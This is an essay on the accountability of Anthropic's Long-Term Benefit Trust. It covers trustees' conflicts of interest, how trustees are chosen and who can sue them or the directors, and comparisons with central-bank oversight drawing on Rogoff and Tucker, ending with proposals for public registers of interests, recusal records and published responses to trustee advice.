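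A longer waiting period would make little difference twelve years after Bernanke left office, so disclosure is the more useful remedy. Anthropic could publish a list of the meetings that trustees hold with regulators on its behalf, with the date and subject of each. This would take little work if such meetings are as rare as they appear to be.

### Reputation and Lawrence Summers

A trustee's reputation is valuable to the company and can itself create a conflict of interest. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, when Sam Altman returned as chief executive. He resigned in November 2025, a week after a congressional committee released emails between him and Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The controversy was unrelated to OpenAI's models or his votes as a director.

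When an overseer is publicly accused of wrongdoing, his interests may conflict with the organisation's. He may want to stay because resigning looks like an admission of guilt, while his colleagues want him to leave before the story damages them too. Recusal does little to help, because the accusation affects everything he does in public, and he cannot remove the conflict by selling an asset, as he could if it came from owning shares.

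Disclosure helps most before the appointment. Candidates can tell the trustees about anything in their past that might later embarrass the Trust, and the trustees can check for themselves. If something emerges afterwards, the other trustees can part with a colleague fairly gently when his one-year term ends. They would have to be careful, though, because managers who disliked a demanding trustee could use a minor embarrassment as an excuse to press for his departure.

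A famous trustee may also care too much about having been right, a problem that is less dramatic but probably more common. Suppose Bernanke predicted in public that AI would destroy few jobs, and Anthropic's data later began to show that it was destroying many. He would have a personal reason to doubt the data, and Anthropic, which sells the technology, would have a commercial reason to agree with him. Neither reason depends on owning shares. He could stay out of decisions about whether and how to publish the results, and Anthropic could release enough data for other economists to check them.

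## To whom does a trustee answer?

Bernanke answers mainly to the other trustees, who decide each year whether he keeps his post. Anthropic and some of its long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees, but members of the public cannot, even though the Trust exists for their benefit. The public also could not read the agreement that sets out the Trust's duties until October 2026.

As chair of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke answered to elected politicians. In January 2010, the Senate confirmed him for a second term by 70 votes to 30, the closest vote any Fed chair had faced until then. His first term as an Anthropic trustee should end in July 2027, and at most five people will vote on whether to renew it.

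### How trustees choose one another

Anthropic picked the first five trustees, of whom only Shah still serves. The serving trustees choose new ones. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the Trust compared this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors fill empty seats. They said terms last one year so that trustees reassess each other often.

The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new trustees. If that duty also applies to renewals, Amodei can comment every year on the people who oversee him. The lawyers mention no shareholder, founder or government with a right to block the trustees' choice.

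The lawyers also don't mention any way for trustees to dismiss a colleague mid-term. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company and trust cases, can remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, but in most disputes it would be quicker to wait for the term to end.

Because the trustees choose their own successors, investors can't fill the Trust with people who want faster growth. But nobody outside the Trust can correct the trustees if they gradually choose people who think alike or are too friendly with management. Jesse Fried told Fortune that people should judge OpenAI's governance over decades and "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as today's directors. The same advice applies to Anthropic, where someone who trusts Bernanke must also trust the people he helps choose and the people they choose after he leaves.

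### Who can enforce the trust agreement?

If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandchildren, they can sue a trustee who misuses it. Anthropic's Trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries of this kind, so its agreement has to name somebody else to enforce it. In 2023, according to the lawyers, it named Anthropic and groups of shareholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. The lawyers did not give the required percentage or period.

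The agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 takes precedence over the lawyers' account if the two differ. Rijo lists it among the last exhibits. Anthropic does not explain on the cover of the prospectus how trustees get their seats or who can sue them.

People who bought shares in November have held them for about two weeks, so they probably can't yet use this right. Amazon and Google are more likely to qualify. Their Class N shares carry no votes, but the rule, as the lawyers describe it, counts equity. A reader commenting on AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* guessed that the waiting period was meant to deter corporate raiders. Such an investor might buy a large stake, bring in managers who care less about safety, and sell once the share price rose.

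In practice, the right to sue protects mainly against trustees who are too strict. If the trustees let Anthropic release a dangerous model without asking any questions, they would be neglecting the Trust's purpose, but Anthropic would be unlikely to sue over leniency that benefited it, and its shareholders would have little reason to either. If the trustees replaced two directors to stop a profitable launch, an investor would have a motive to sue. The lawyers write that trustees must ensure the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, so the investor could argue that they had ignored profit, though he might well lose.

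Another reader asked why Anthropic had not set up a charitable trust. State attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts on the public's behalf, so the public would have had a representative in court. Anthropic may have decided against one because a charitable trust must serve charitable purposes, and Anthropic's trust also has to allow for profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but no official has comparable authority over Anthropic's trustees.

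### Who can sue the directors?

Delaware law lets only shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

The share sale therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $30 billion. Now that the company is listed, anyone with about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offering price of $83, can sue. A campaign group or a university could afford that. McQue (2026) reported critics' doubts about the listing in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, and those critics could also sue if they bought that many shares.

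People without shares have no such right to sue, because under the statute directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so a wider rule would let more than eight billion people sue, and some could complain that the board had released a medical model too early while others complained that it had waited too long. People harmed by a model can still sue the company under ordinary liability law, but they have to prove their own injury.

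Shareholders who do sue will probably lose. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. A board that read the safety tests and then approved a release would nearly always be protected. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, as ABC News reported. Judges also have few precedents. Few public benefit corporations have listed shares, and those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

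The trustees seem unable to sue over the purpose, because their single Class T share has no economic value and falls far short of either threshold. They can instead replace the directors, which is faster and doesn't require a judge.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T share, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to KSL. Only shareholders could then enforce those provisions.

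### What a central banker owes the public

Democracies accept unelected central bankers because they have to explain themselves in public and work towards a goal that elected politicians chose.

| | Federal Reserve | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Congress, by law | Anthropic, in its charter |
| Who appoints | The president, with the Senate's consent | The serving trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
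| Length of term | 14 years for a governor, four for the chair | One year |
| Public questioning | The chair testifies to Congress twice a year | No known requirement |
| Record of decisions | Votes by name the same day, minutes after three weeks, transcripts after five years | No published votes or minutes |
| Measurable target | 2% inflation | None |

Bernanke himself introduced the Fed's inflation target in January 2012. When inflation reached about 7% in 2022, senators did not need to understand the Fed's models to ask Jerome Powell, then its chair, what had gone wrong.

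The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company against five aims. Two of them are that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. Anthropic makes this assessment itself, and if no catastrophe happens, outsiders won't know whether the trustees' care prevented one or they were just lucky.

### Rogoff's strict central banker

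Economists have also argued that the right kind of unelected official can serve the public better than politicians. Kenneth Rogoff made the best-known version of this argument in 1985, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to break its promise, because an unexpected rise in prices briefly creates jobs. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

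A simple version of the model shows how a central banker who puts less weight on output than the government does can lower inflation. Suppose the government wants output to be 2% above the level the economy can sustain, and gives output the same weight as inflation, a weight of 1. Inflation then averages 1 × 2 = 2 percentage points above target. A central banker who gives output a weight of 0.5 brings this down to 0.5 × 2 = 1 point.

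But he will also do less to help in a recession. If a shock would cut output by 3%, the government would ease policy until the loss was 3 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5%. The central banker would stop at a loss of 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 2%. Rogoff concluded that a country should appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than most people do but still cares about jobs.

Rogoff's argument applies to Anthropic only by analogy, because he was not writing about companies. A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models has a similar problem. The promise becomes harder to keep when a model is ready and a competitor is close behind, and outsiders who expect this will not believe the developer. A trustee who puts more weight on safety than the managers do could make the promise more credible. But such a trustee would also sometimes wait too long to approve a release, for example if hospitals under attack needed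 the new model to find flaws in their software.

The analogy fails in two ways. First, Rogoff's central banker sets the interest rate, while Bernanke cannot delay an AI model himself. Second, the government in Rogoff's model knows how strict its central banker is and chooses him for that reason. Bernanke's views on inflation are well documented, but he has said very little about how much risk from AI he would accept, and only the other trustees had a say in whether that amount was right.

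### Tucker's tests for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give power to officials it cannot easily dismiss. His conditions are that the legislature can state the goal clearly and oversee the work, that politicians have real trouble keeping their own promises in that field, that the officials' tools are known to work, and that there are enough experts outside the agency to criticise it. The officials also should not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

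The Trust would pass some of these tests. Commercial pressure makes promises about safety hard to keep, and METR and others can criticise Anthropic's assessments from outside. It would do badly on the rest. Its goal is vague, and nobody has yet shown that replacing directors makes AI models safer. Decisions about releasing a model can also involve large value judgements, such as how much risk to strangers is acceptable for faster medical research. No legislature gave the trustees the task of making these judgements or reviews how they perform it.

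A defender of the Trust could fairly object that Tucker's tests are for public power. Anthropic is a private company, and at most companies shareholders alone choose the directors. Governments can still regulate Anthropic, and customers can leave. On this view the Trust is an extra safeguard that Anthropic did not have to create, and it would be odd to criticise the Trust for lacking a democratic mandate that no other company's board has.

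The objection is right about the trustees' legal position, but it is less convincing when Anthropic offers the Trust as a reason to believe that someone is looking after the public's interests. Other boards don't usually claim to act for humanity, and people can reasonably ask how they would find out if that claim were false.

### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 but did not publish the trust agreement. In 2024, the website AI Lab Watch argued that the Trust might be powerless, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how large a majority of shareholders could override the trustees. If a few big investors held most of the shares, that majority might be easy to reach. AI Lab Watch saw little reason to withhold such details unless they would make Anthropic look bad.

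Readers disputed the word "powerless". One compared the trustees to an American president, who has real power even though Congress can override a veto. He put the chance that the Trust was powerless below 5%, taking the word to mean that investors could easily stop it, for instance with a simple majority. Another put the chance above 10%. A third suggested that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic was hiding them from investors who feared a repeat of the crisis at OpenAI. AI Lab Watch replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted that investors disliked the Trust's independence.

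Anthropic kept the Trust agreement secret until it sold shares to the public. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed the agreement, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Bilanz still called the Trust opaque. The share sale closed within a month of the filing, so the terms evidently did not scare investors away. This is evidence against the theory that Anthropic had to hide the terms for commercial reasons, at least by 2026.

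Part of the 2024 criticism is now out of date. The Trust has appointed a majority of the board, its agreement is on file, and the shares held by Amazon and Google mostly carry no votes. But AI Lab Watch also asked Anthropic to promise to announce changes to the Trust's powers, and that request still matters. For example, by October the certificate of incorporation no longer included the rule that some decisions could need the approval of 61% of the directors, as loops noted in a blog post that few investors will have read.

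Listed companies must generally report changes to their certificate of incorporation within four business days. This rule may not cover the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed among its additional exhibits rather than with its charter documents.

Other companies have been more open. The trust agreement for Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, is public. The Oversight Board (2023) has also published amendments to the agreement and the full updated text. The Trust's designers knew this example well, because Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who first proposed the board to Facebook, worked with Anthropic's lawyers on the Trust.

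Some legal scholars have a deeper objection, which publishing documents cannot answer. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that asking corporate leaders to serve many groups makes them less accountable to shareholders and does little for anyone else, because leaders can justify almost any decision by citing one group or another. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tallarita about Anthropic's trustees and what could make a promise of safety last when it conflicts with profit. Appointing trustees who own no shares partly addresses this objection, because they have no financial reason to favour investors. They could still excuse a poor decision by appealing to humanity's long-term benefit, which is even harder to check than the interests of workers or customers.

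### Would openness make trustees less frank?

The best argument for confidentiality is that people speak more freely in private. If managers expect their doubts about a model to become public, they may stop sharing them with the trustees. Some technical details should stay secret in any case.

The Fed offers some evidence on how disclosure affects deliberation. Staff used to record the meetings of its interest rate committee to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In 1993, the members learned that transcripts survived, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Newer members came better prepared but also became more inclined to go along with the others.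 The study suggests that the better preparation mattered more.

Full transcripts could do more harm at Anthropic than at the Fed, because Anthropic's trustees depend on managers to volunteer information, while Fed officials get their statistics from staff who work for them. But protecting candour is a reason to withhold only what people say in meetings, not which companies a trustee advises or how often the trustees met.

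### Four ways to tell the public more

A public register of interests would be the easiest improvement. It would list each trustee's jobs, paid advisory work and large investments, and any money that Anthropic gives to the trustee's employer. British members of parliament must report new interests within 28 days, and trustees could do the same. A register would have shown at once whether Bernanke still advised Citadel when he joined. It would need a minimum value to exclude trivial connections. Some candidates might dislike the loss of privacy, but Bernanke disclosed his finances every year at the Fed.

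The register should come with a record of recusals, because a list of conflicts does not show what anyone did about them. Each entry could give the trustee's name, the date and the general subject. The entries should appear about a year after the recusal, because news of a recusal can tip off traders. The record would also show whether any trustee had to recuse himself too often to do the job.

The trustees already have a small part in Anthropic's annual *Public Benefit Report*. After the company assesses itself, they close the report with a commentary, which runs two pages according to the table of contents. The report goes beyond Delaware law, which only requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders every two years. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

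A separate report by the trustees would be more useful if it contained facts that others could check. Without them, it could easily become another advertisement for the company. The report might state, for example, that the trustees met 12 times, asked for information 20 times and received it 18 times. It could also state whether they had requested an outside review of a Risk Report and, if not, why. None of this would reveal a trade secret.

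The most valuable change would be to require Anthropic to announce publicly when it rejects the trustees' formal advice and give its reasons. Anthropic could keep its right to refuse. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, can make recommendations to British regulators, who must either follow them or explain publicly why they haven't. Meta has promised to respond publicly to the Oversight Board's policy recommendations within 60 days.

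Managers would probably resist this change more than the others. A notice that the trustees had wanted to delay a model could lower the share price. Trustees might hesitate to put their advice in writing, and managers might urge them to give it by phone instead. Publishing the notice 90 days after the decision would reduce the pressure, but the notice would then come too late to affect the model's release.

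Even a late notice would help trustees who lose an argument. A trustee whose advice Anthropic rejects can complain privately or resign, and resignation is too drastic for most disagreements. A notice would let Bernanke put his objection on record without resigning.
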